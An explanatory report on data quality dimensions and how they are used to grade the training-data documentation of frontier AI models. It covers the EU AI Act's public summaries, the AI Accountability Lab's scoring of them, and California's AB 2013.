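# Data quality dimensions as a measure of training-data documentation for frontier AI models

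## Data quality dimensions and training-data documentation

A data quality dimension is an aspect of data by which people judge it. Examples include completeness (whether anything is missing), consistency (whether parts of the data contradict each other), timeliness (whether the data is recent enough), and provenance (where the data came from and what people have done to it since). Researchers on databases and information systems have worked with lists of these dimensions since the 1980s, mostly to find out why banks and factories could not rely on their own records.

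The same dimensions are now also used to assess the documentation of AI training data. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, seldom let outsiders examine the training corpus, which is all the data used to train a model. They provide documentation instead, which is a written description of the data. European Union law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and since 2026 researchers have graded these summaries on each dimension, much as earlier researchers graded customer databases.

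People can easily infer too much about a model from a grade of that kind. Training data shapes what a model does, but whether a developer with excellent data documentation has told the public anything about the model depends on what the grade measures.

### Where the dimensions come from

Most early lists of data quality dimensions came from researchers' own sense of what mattered. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) instead asked people who use data what mattered to them. They borrowed their method from marketing research, treating data as a product and its users as customers.

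Wang and Strong began by asking 25 people working in industry and 112 MBA students who had used data in earlier jobs to write down whatever came to mind when they thought of data quality. The respondents then read 32 prompts and added more, producing a list of 179 attributes. After a trial run, Wang and Strong kept 118 of these and mailed a questionnaire to 1,500 alumni of an MBA programme, who rated each attribute from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). They received 355 usable replies (24%). A factor analysis, a statistical technique for grouping items that respondents rate alike, reduced the 118 attributes to 20 dimensions.

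Twenty was too many to work with, so they had another 30 people sort the dimensions on index cards. Eighteen of them made piles of their own devising. Wang and Strong then dropped five dimensions, adjusted their categories, and gave the remaining fifteen cards to the other twelve people along with descriptions of four categories. Those twelve put a card where the researchers expected it 81% of the time. The final scheme looks like this:

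- Intrinsic quality: accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation
- Contextual quality: value-added, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount of data
- Representational quality: interpretability, ease of understanding, representational consistency, concise representation
- Accessibility: accessibility, access security

The study has obvious limits. The raters were American business graduates thinking about business records, and they saw the attributes without definitions. They rated most attributes as important, with 99 of the 118 averaging 5 or better on a scale where lower numbers mean greater importance. "Accuracy" ranked first, with a mean of 1.77. The survey measured which properties users say they value, but did not test whether data with those properties leads to better decisions or other outcomes.

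Two results of the card sorting are important for AI documentation. Wang and Strong had originally grouped completeness with accuracy, as a property of the data itself. Only four of the eighteen sorters agreed, and twelve put it with relevance to the task. The twelve seem right, since judging whether data is complete requires knowing what it should contain, which depends on its intended use. Traceability, the closest dimension on the list to provenance, may matter most to anyone investigating an AI model, but it was among the five dimensions that Wang and Strong dropped. The sorters could not agree on where it belonged, and the raters had not ranked it highly.

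### Fitness for use and conformance

Data quality dimensions draw on two older ideas of quality from manufacturing. Joseph Juran defined quality as fitness for use, or how well a product serves its user's purpose. Philip Crosby defined it as conformance to requirements, or whether a product meets its written specification. Wang and Strong followed Juran and defined data quality as "data that are fit for use by data consumers".

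Data can meet its specification and still be unfit for its intended use. Suppose a developer specifies a corpus of English web pages, collected between January and June, with no duplicates and no page under 200 words. A corpus can meet all these requirements and be useless for a model that has to answer questions in Welsh. Wang and Strong describe a real case at an investment firm, where managers believed their databases were essentially perfect because the values were accurate. Users told them that some of the data arrived too late, that nobody could tell dollars from pounds or yen, and that users wanted to know more about the sources before they would trust the figures.

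In machine learning, cleaner data can be less suitable for training a model. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning*, give the example of models for detecting eye disease. A model trained on noise-free images can fail on the slightly varied images that clinics produce.

Conformance has one big practical advantage, which is that two people with the same checklist can get the same answer without knowing what the data is for. Fitness for use depends on the user. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books needs different information from the documentation than an engineer who wants to know why a model gives bad medical advice. In practice, scores nearly always measure conformance, and fitness is considered only when someone decides what goes on the checklist.

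### Turning a dimension into a number

"Data Quality Assessment" (2002), by Leo Pipino, Yang Lee and Richard Wang (who also co-wrote the 1996 study), describes three ways to score a data quality dimension.

The simple ratio is 1 minus the share of outcomes that are undesirable. If 50 of a table's 1,000 cells are empty, its completeness is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95.

The minimum or maximum applies to dimensions with several components. Taking the minimum is cautious because the dimension then scores no higher than its weakest component. In the formula for timeliness, the maximum keeps the score from falling below zero.

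The weighted average multiplies each component by a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Pipino, Lee and Wang recommend it only to organisations that have a good idea of how much each component matters.

The choice between these affects how complete a collection is judged to be. Suppose a collection has 1,000 web documents, and each record should give the source address, the date and the licence, but only 950 records have the address, 800 have the date and 500 have the licence. Its completeness score would depend on which of these was chosen.

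| Way of scoring | Calculation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio over all cells | 2,250 / 3,000 | 0.75 |
| Minimum over the three fields | min(0.95, 0.80, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| Weighted average, for a copyright lawyer | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Weighted average, for someone tracing where text came from | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Simple ratio over records with no gap at all | between 250 and 500 of 1,000 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

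The completeness score therefore ranges from 0.25 to 0.86 for the same data. The last row is a range because the score depends on whether the gaps fall in the same records or in different ones. All the scores would stay the same even if all 500 licences were wrong, because completeness measures only whether an entry is present.

The same effects appear in real data. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) wrote software for 20 standard metrics, each a single measurement that counts towards a dimension's score. They tested it on HOSP, a widely used benchmark table of 1,000 hospital records. Before they deliberately damaged the data, its completeness was 98.7% when measured as the share of cells with a value, but only 83.3% when measured as the share of rows with no missing values.

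They then deliberately damaged the data. In one test, they swapped values within a column at a rate of 50%, so that one hospital's row contained another's details. The five metrics that count gaps did not change. A check on whether each value was acceptable for its column fell by only 0.004, because a swapped value is still acceptable there. Only the metrics that compare values with each other clearly detected the swaps. A check of learned rules linking one column to another fell by 0.887, and a language model's score for each value in the context of its row fell by 0.567.

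One metric, "risk of data inconsistency", even improved when errors were added to the data. It gives higher scores to columns in which each value occurs only once. The clean table scored 0.037, and the score rose by 0.376 when Jung and colleagues injected typing errors, because every misspelling created a new unique value. The metric makes sense for identification numbers, and Jung and colleagues warn against using it on columns where values should repeat.

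Jung and colleagues also report that scores fall together with the performance of a machine learning model. They trained the model on clean data and put the errors into the test data, so the experiment shows that a model does worse on flawed input and that the metrics detect the errors. They did not test what happens to a model that learns from flawed data, which makes the result weaker evidence for an auditor who wants to link data quality to model behaviour.

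### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish a general list of data quality dimensions as ISO/IEC 25012, *Software engineering — Software product Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2008). They reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025, so the 2008 text is still current. It applies to data in a structured format, such as a database, and has fifteen dimensions, which it calls characteristics. Five are inherent, meaning that they concern the data itself: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness. Availability, portability and recoverability depend on the computer system that holds the data. The other seven are both inherent and system-dependent, and they include traceability, which Wang and Strong had dropped twelve years earlier. The standard also moves completeness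 back to the inherent dimensions, where Wang and Strong's sorters had refused to put it.

The newer ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, and all six parts are now out. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), published in July 2024, sets the vocabulary. It defines data quality as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specified context". This definition is based on conformance to requirements, but "a specified context" also brings in fitness for use. ISO/IEC's Part 2 (2024), published that November, contains the dimensions and metrics. ISO/IEC's Part 3 (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality and contains no metrics, while ISO/IEC's Part 4 (2024) covers processes such as labelling. ISO/IEC's Part 5 (2025) is for boards and senior managers, and ISO/IEC's Part 6 (2026), a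 technical report published in May 2026, covers how to chart the results. The European standards body CEN approved Part 2 in May 2025, and the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gave national standards bodies until November 2025 to adopt it. This obliges the national bodies to publish the standard but does not oblige AI developers to use it.

Part 2 keeps all fifteen older dimensions except confidentiality, which has no clause of its own, and adds nine. The table lists the new dimensions, their metrics, and what Jung and colleagues think a computer would need to calculate the metrics.

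| Added dimension | Metrics | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | share of records audited, share auditable | the data alone |
| Balance | brightness, resolution, bounding boxes and counts of images | the data alone |
| Diversity | label richness and abundance; component richness, category size | the data alone for labels; expert judgement for the rest |
| Effectiveness | of features, category sizes and labels | expert judgement |
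| Identifiability | identifiability ratio | expert judgement |
| Relevance | of features and of records | clean reference data or a setting chosen by an expert |
| Representativeness | representativeness ratio | expert judgement |
| Similarity | sample similarity, tightness, independence | a chosen statistical method |
| Timeliness | timeliness | clean reference data or a setting chosen by an expert |

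Most of the additions describe how a dataset relates to the world and to the task, which is where one would look for effects on a model. A computer cannot score most of them unaided. Representativeness clearly bears on how a model treats people who are rare in its data, but scoring it takes an expert's opinion, and the balance metrics are for images.

Jung and colleagues state that the ISO metrics are hardly used. Most of them are a ratio A/B, where B is the number of items to which a requirement applies and A is the number that meet it. The standards don't specify how to decide whether an item meets the requirement. For example, the metric for "syntactic accuracy" requires a count of the syntactically accurate values, but the standards don't explain how to recognise one. Jung and colleagues wrote software that makes these decisions for single tables. A corpus of web text is not a table and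 has no clean reference copy to compare it with, so most of the difficulty remains for language models' training data.

The names of the dimensions are also used inconsistently. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) examined the documentation and source code of seven open-source tools for checking data. It found "completeness" used both for counting a table's rows and for looking for empty cells, and the same check called conformance, compliance and validity. Timeliness is especially confusing. In the ISO standards, currentness means that data is the right age, and timeliness means how soon data becomes available after the event it describes, but many other writers use the two terms interchangeably. Here, timeliness is used in the everyday sense of being recent enough for the use.

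Specialists are suspicious of any single number for data quality, with some reason. *How to Define the Quality of Data?* (2025), a literature survey, concludes that data quality remains a qualitative concept that metrics capture only in part.

### Documents about training data

Machine learning researchers came to documentation differently. Around 2018, several groups noticed that researchers were sharing datasets with almost no information about their contents, and proposed standard forms for describing them.

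The best-known documentation format is the datasheet. "Datasheets for Datasets", by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2018), adapts the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. Its long list of questions for a dataset's makers covers why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, also in 2018. A data statement describes the people who spoke or wrote the text, the people who labelled it, the language and variety they used, and the situation in which the text was produced. Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson introduced data cards at Google in 2022. Data cards arrange information in layers, from an overview that anyone can read to the details of the decisions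 made in creating the dataset.

None of these forms yields a score. Their designers wanted to help readers judge whether a dataset was fit for a particular use, and they had in mind datasets with clear boundaries, made by people who knew what was in them. A frontier model's training data is harder to describe, partly because training happens in stages, each with a different kind of data.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus made up largely of web pages, books and computer code. The corpus is so large that no one has read more than a small fraction of it. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a far smaller set of examples they have chosen, such as questions paired with the kind of answer they want. These examples can strongly affect the model's manner. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person, program or another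 model grades them, and training makes the higher-graded kind of output more likely. Some of the data at any of these stages may be synthetic, meaning that a model generated it.

Documentation forms such as datasheets fit reinforcement learning worst. The text that the model learns from does not exist until training is under way, so there is no finished dataset to describe. Before training, a developer can describe only the tasks and how they will be graded. A developer could document its pretraining corpus faultlessly and still leave out the grading rule that made the model behave as it does. Whether that documentation counts as incomplete depends on what the checklist requires.

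### Data, document and process

A data quality score can describe the data, the document about the data, or the process that made the data, and mixing these up causes a lot of confusion. Jung and colleagues scored the data when they counted empty cells. Someone who checks whether a developer answered every question on a form is scoring the document, and an inspector who asks whether a company reviews its labels and keeps records of changes is scoring the process.

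The ISO/IEC 5259 series distinguishes the data, the documentation and the process. The final draft of Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), uses "target data" for the data being measured and "data quality report" for the document that records the results. The process is covered separately in Part 3.

A quality dimension means something different for data than for its documentation. A corpus is complete if it contains the data it ought to, while a document is complete if it contains all the information somebody required. Documentation can therefore be perfect even when the data is very poor. For example, the makers of a dataset of 1,000 questions about drug doses might deliberately make every answer too high by a factor of a hundred, to test whether checking software would catch the errors. Their datasheet explains this and gives the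 date, licence, method and number of records. It is complete, consistent, correct and up to date, so it would get full marks on any sensible scale, even though the data is unfit for training a medical chatbot.

The datasheet in this example is still useful, because a person who reads it learns that the doses are wrong. They could not have learned this from its score of 1.0, because a score records only whether an answer is present. Reading a document may therefore help an auditor a great deal even when its score does not help at all.

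A documentation score can also underrate good data, since a carefully assembled dataset may have no documentation and score zero. A company may also follow an excellent process exactly but give its annotators bad instructions, so that even careful annotators all mislabel the data in the same way. A good process does make good data more likely, and people who document carefully probably take care with their data too. But that is a guess about people's habits, and a developer who knows that only the documentation is graded has every reason to focus on it.

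Correctness, the agreement between a document's statements and the facts, is the dimension that would turn a score for the document into evidence about the data. It is also the hardest to check from outside. Anyone with a checklist can score completeness, and a careful reader can look for contradictions, but verifying a developer's statements requires the data, the model, or another independent source.

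Even a correct and detailed account of the training data does not by itself explain what the model does. A behaviour audit investigates what a model does, under which conditions, and why. An auditor can partly answer the first two questions by running the model on many varied inputs, for example to check whether it gives the same medical advice in Welsh as in English, or whether it flatters a user who mentions being an expert. The reason for a behaviour often lies in training, and an auditor with no access to the corpus must rely on the documentation to find it.

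The eight cases that follow examine whether such an auditor could have learned anything about a model's behaviour from a high score on the dimensions. The more promising way to find out is to take changes in training that are known to have altered a model's behaviour and ask whether they would have changed the score. If a developer could have made such a change and still received full marks, the auditor could not have relied on full marks to rule it out. The alternative is to score the documentation of many models and test whether the scores correlate with some measure of behaviour, such as how often each model misleads its users. That would settle little, because there are too few frontier models and they differ in too many other ways.

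## Scoring the EU's public summaries of training data

The simplest way to score documentation is to list the facts it should contain and count how many are there. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) does this for 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites for sharing machine-learning data (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository). Most of its list comes from "Datasheets for Datasets". It marks each item 1 if the information is on the dataset's download page, 0 if it isn't, and "not applicable" if the item makes no sense for that dataset. A dataset's score is the average of its marks.

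Very few datasets scored above 50%. The pages covered uses best, with 95 of the 100 describing tasks that people had already used the data for and 62 recommending uses. They contained almost nothing about where the data might go wrong. Only two mentioned an unsuitable use, and none had an erratum. Thirty-nine explained how the makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and 19 gave the collection period.

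The averages are low partly because the scores are based on a long list of desirable items. Six of the 39 items were missing for all 100 datasets, including "pair plots", which are grids of charts that plot each variable against every other. Every item counts the same, so leaving out a chart lowers a dataset's score as much as leaving out a warning. The zero for errata is also ambiguous, because a dataset has no errata to publish if nobody has found a mistake in it.

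The information documented depended heavily on the website. Licence terms were on every OpenML and UC Irvine page but on only 48% of the Hugging Face pages. Rondina and colleagues attribute gaps like this to whether a site's standard form has a field for the information.

Other researchers have written more demanding checklists for dataset pages. Eshta Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, based theirs on data curation, the part of library science that deals with selecting, describing and preserving data. But these checklists are for datasets shared voluntarily. For frontier models, there was little documentation to score until the EU introduced a compulsory form.

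### What providers have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This includes providers of open-source models. They must use a template written by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

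The template has three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and its model, ticks the kinds of data it used (text, images, audio, video or other), picks one of three size bands for each, and describes the languages and other general characteristics of the data. The second covers sources: public datasets, private datasets, websites that the provider crawled, user data and synthetic data. The third covers what the provider did to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

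The amount of detail a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from. A provider that licensed data from rightsholders has to disclose very little about it, because the rightsholders already know about the deal. A provider that ran its own crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, has to name the crawler, describe how it behaves and give the dates of collection. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. For small companies, the list is the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Two weeks after the template appeared, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether to calculate the 10% for each kind of content separately or for all of it together.

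The summaries are mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. The European Commission also mentions researchers who want to study a model's limitations and risks, so the law is partly concerned with model behaviour. But the Commission decided to protect as trade secrets the details that an auditor of behaviour would want. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, yet providers do not have to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources" or precisely how they curate data and train their models. A provider could change how often each source appears in training, or which outputs earn a reward in reinforcement learning, and publish the same summary.

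According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025 need a summary from their first day on the market, while older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When a company modifies someone else's model, its summary has to cover only the data used for the modification.

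### Six dimensions and 242 metrics

The Commission did not explain how to judge the quality of a summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote a scoring system for this purpose in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the research.

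They started with 54 papers on the quality of data and technical documentation, kept the seven most relevant, and listed the dimensions that appeared in at least three of those seven. This gave them sixteen, which they cut to six:

- Transparency: clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness
- Usefulness: accessibility (whether people can find and navigate the document) and comprehension (whether its intended readers can understand it)

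Traceability and up-to-dateness were both cut from the sixteen dimensions. Wang and Strong had dropped traceability from their own list thirty years earlier. The individual metrics still partly cover both dimensions. For instance, one metric is whether the provider gives the latest date on which it collected data.

Blankvoort and colleagues then divided the template into seven parts and added an eighth, "Document", for matters such as version numbers and whether the file is easy to find. They wrote 242 yes-or-no questions across the eight parts and assigned each one to a single dimension. The field for the provider's name and contact details, for example, has four questions. Two measure completeness (whether the name is given and whether the contact details are), one measures comprehension (whether the name points to a specific organisation), and one measures clarity (whether the contact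 is more than a general company address).

An evaluator marks each metric 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and multiplies the mark by a weight from 1 to 25. The format of a date has a weight of 1, contact details 5, and the list of crawled domains 25. A summary with a correctly formatted date but no domain list would get 1 of the 26 points available for those two metrics. Metrics that don't apply are excluded from the calculation. Optional fields count as if they were mandatory, which rewards providers for volunteering information.

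Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights by discussing what would happen if each piece of information were missing, which is normal practice in this field. The weights look sensible for a copyright lawyer, but an auditor who cares about model behaviour would choose very different ones.

### The first five summaries

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues tried to find every public summary. They looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found summaries for four models from smaller organisations: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, Bielik v3 from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Bria 3.2 from Bria AI. They also scored a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a public summary.

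The table gives the published scores and grades, and what each model would have got from a plain average of its section scores.

| Model | Transparency, published | Transparency, plain average | Usefulness, published | Usefulness, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 82.5 (B+) | 86.3 (B+) | 86.0 (B+) | 69.8 (C+) |
| Apertus | 92.9 (A) | 95.2 (A+) | 97.1 (A+) | 94.5 (A) |
| Bielik | 88.0 (B+) | 93.2 (A) | 71.1 (C+) | 83.5 (B+) |
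| Phi-4 | 33.3 (D) | 34.5 (D) | 24.5 (F) | 30.3 (D) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0 (B+) | 92.5 (A) | 94.7 (A) | 92.3 (A) |

Apertus's summary scored highest, and Blankvoort and colleagues recommend it as an example for other providers. The PDF follows the template closely and marks every section that does not apply.

Phi-4's summary deserved its last place. It omitted whole sections, including the one on user data. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

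Some of the other deductions have less to do with openness. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 left out the field for commercially available models that had generated synthetic data and put the information in the next one. That section scored 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness. SmolLM3 also lost points because its summary is an interactive web page that is hard to save. SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to its research papers for details of its public datasets, since everything is supposed to be in one document.

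### Two ways to average

The plain averages in the table follow the method that Blankvoort and colleagues describe, which averages the section scores to get the overall score. That method gives Apertus a transparency score of (87.04 + 74.62 + 6 × 100) / 8 = 95.2%, but they report 92.90%.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, on the lab's website, defines the score as the weighted points earned divided by the total available. The published percentages fit this rule. Apertus earned 23.5 of 27 points for the document itself, 97 of 130 for general information, and full marks in the other six sections, for a total of about 477.5 out of 514, or 92.9%. General information accounts for a quarter of the available points, but it would count for an eighth in a plain average of the eight section scores.

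Seven of the ten grades in the table change with the method, and SmolLM3 and Bielik swap places on usefulness, even if readers interpret the summaries the same way.

The lab's rule of counting points is better than a plain average of section scores. Bria has full marks in six of its eight transparency sections, mostly because it trains only on licensed data and has very little to declare. A plain average would give each of those nearly empty sections as much weight as a long one. Counting points gives them little weight, so Bria gets a B+ rather than an A.

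### How to get full marks

Counting points still gives an advantage to providers with nothing to declare. SmolLM3 and Apertus both got 100% for transparency on crawled data because their makers had run no crawlers of their own. When a provider answers "no" to the question about running crawlers, the 42 or so follow-up metrics about crawler names, dates and domains no longer apply. Its model can still learn from huge numbers of web pages if they come from a public dataset that somebody else has crawled.

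A provider's answer on whether it used a crawler can change its score considerably. Suppose a provider has earned 400 of 500 transparency points in the other sections. If it answers "no", this section adds about 6 points, all of which it earns, and its score is 80%, a B+. If it answers "yes", the section adds up to 463 points. If it earns half of those, its score falls to 66%, a C+. Bielik was the only one of the five whose makers had filled in the crawler questions at length. It got a C+, mainly because it scored 84% for transparency and 51% for usefulness in that section.

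Correctness is one of the six dimensions, and many of its metrics measure whether a given field is accurate. The evaluators cannot check the answers, so the AI Accountability Lab assumes that a provider's statements are correct unless something else in the summary contradicts them. The lab includes these metrics so that it can lower a score later if an error comes to light. This is a reasonable way to score summaries from outside a company, but it means that a high correctness score mostly reflects internal consistency. A provider that falsely denied using user data would get full marks for that answer if nothing else in the summary contradicted it.

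The European Commission says that the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether specific content was in the training data.

The way the metrics treat developers' reasons for including data is an even bigger problem for an auditor of behaviour. One clarity metric, with a weight of 10, rewards content descriptions that "refrain from describing the goals for which the content is included". Another, with a weight of 15, penalises providers whose description of removing illegal content mentions how they selected data to improve the model's capabilities. These rules help keep the form tidy, but a developer's reasons for including something are some of the best evidence of how it expected the data to affect the model. A provider could lose points for explaining, in the wrong section, that it had added medical conversations to make its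 model more cautious.

Something like this may have happened to Apertus. About two thirds of the transparency points it lost were for clarity, and Blankvoort and colleagues mention that some of its fields contained superfluous information.

A few of the fields bear on a model's behaviour, although the score does not reflect this. A provider should list the languages in its data and describe any regional or demographic characteristics, which an auditor might use to predict where the model will do badly. SpeakLeash wrote that Bielik's data included Polish and EU legal and administrative material, along with the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia, which is a decent clue to what the model might be good at. The names of the models that generated synthetic data may also matter, since models can pass on traits through such data.

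Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had only five documents, and they expect to revise the metrics as more appear. They accept that providers may dispute the weights. They also acknowledge that they had no outside validation from rightsholders, regulators or civil society groups, so the "usefulness" score reflects what three researchers think would be useful. They asked the four providers with labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote, and it agreed with the issues they had found.

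The scoring also had little independent checking. One person scored each summary, and another reviewed the scores after seeing the first person's answers. They recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring separately would have shown how much the result depends on the scorer, which could be quite a lot for questions like whether a description contains "any other relevant information".

### From five summaries to eighty

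The largest developers were slow to publish their summaries. In December 2025 the policy organisation Open Future found no proper summary for any of the new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. OpenAI had described GPT-5's training data in one sentence. Pandit and Gahntz were still making the same complaint in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

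Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests that one reason for the delay may be developers' reluctance to reveal that they all use more or less the same pretraining data, which is everything publicly available that they can get. Their lists of top domains would then look nearly identical. If that is right, the summaries would do little to explain why the models behave differently. The differences would have to come from the proportions of data, the filtering or the later stages of training, and the template contains little about any of them.

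Google, Meta and OpenAI had filed summaries by mid-2026. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares their summaries for Gemini 3 Pro, Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 with those from smaller organisations, covering eleven models from seven providers in all. Every provider ticked the box for public datasets, so that answer doesn't distinguish between them. The answers about user data were more informative. OpenAI and Meta ticked "yes", and OpenAI specified that it meant data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The makers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 ticked "no".

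The size bands have already stopped being much use. Text data comes in three sizes, measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes:

- less than 1 billion tokens
- 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens
- more than 10 trillion tokens

Gemini 3 Pro, Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 are all in the top band for training-data size, as is SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Maynard points out that a regulator can't tell a model trained on 12 trillion tokens from one trained on 50 trillion. The middle band is no more informative, because its upper limit is ten thousand times its lower one. All of these providers can get full marks by selecting the correct band.

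More summaries arrived around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August, reported that most summaries got around a C for transparency and less for usefulness. The researchers found some of the summaries almost by accident. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with regular new editions, did not specify which edition, so nobody could work out which pages their models were trained on. None named the websites they crawled, although the template explicitly requires it. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, so website owners cannot block them.

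The wording was also often vague. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. A reader cannot tell whether Microsoft filtered anything for the model in question. A yes-or-no count would give such answers full marks simply because the field contains text. The clarity metrics at least let an evaluator deduct points for vague wording.

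The AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries by the start of December 2026 and graded 64 of them, including for transparency, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek had filed summaries by then.

| Transparency grade | Number of summaries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | Pleias 1.0, Apertus, Kolibri-1 |
| B+ or B | 9 | SmolLM3, Bielik, Nemotron 3 |
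| C+ | 24 | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| C | 22 | Claude Opus 5, Mistral Large 3, Muse Spark, Grok 4.5 |
| D+ or D | 3 | DeepSeek-V4, Midjourney, Phi-4 |

All six A grades went to European organisations: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. The companies with the most capable models are nearly all in the C range, and their usefulness grades are mostly C or D+.

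The grades follow the company much more closely than the model. OpenAI's six graded summaries, which include those for GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and an image generator, all got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Seven of Anthropic's eight got a C and a D+. This pattern would be expected if each company's legal department reuses its own text. The grades also shouldn't be read as evidence of how a model behaves, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra got the same grades regardless of how they differ. Letter grades are coarse, and the percentages behind them may differ slightly, but those differences would reflect how somebody filled in a form.

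In what it calls a preliminary analysis, the lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. Google has 14 of them, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and the video generator Veo 3.1. Anthropic has six, all from older Claude generations, and OpenAI and IBM have four each. IBM, Writer and ServiceNow do not appear to have filed any summaries. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. It has since listed summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, but still none from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei.

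### Enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after gaining new powers, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site that these developers had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models separate safety questions about how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators,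 and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not replying.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. For questions about behaviour, this would be far more useful than the summaries, since evaluators would be looking at what the model does. But the copyright requests may improve the summaries by giving most of them their first outside check for correctness. A company has to answer the Commission by law, and its answers could contradict what it has published.

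Article 10, another rule in the AI Act, sounds much closer to the traditional dimensions. It requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The rule applies to the data itself, so a provider could not satisfy it just by filling in a form well. It also ties completeness to a purpose, as Wang and Strong's card sorters did.

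Article 10 would be more useful to an auditor for a narrow system than for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose against which to judge whether its data is complete. The article was due to apply in August 2026 with the other high-risk rules. When negotiations on a delay broke down in the spring, The EU AI Act Newsletter gave December 2027 as the proposed new date. The negotiators then agreed to postpone the rules, as Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported on 7 May. By August, the law firm newsletter Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) described the revised timelines as part of the amended Act. Providers of high-risk systems therefore have more time before that standard applies to their data.

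## California's disclosure law and what its disclosures allow others to check

AB 2013, California's equivalent of the EU rule, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) to post documentation about the system's training data on their own website, but it provides no template. They must do this before each release and each substantial modification, whether or not they charge for the system. The law also covers systems released since January 2022.

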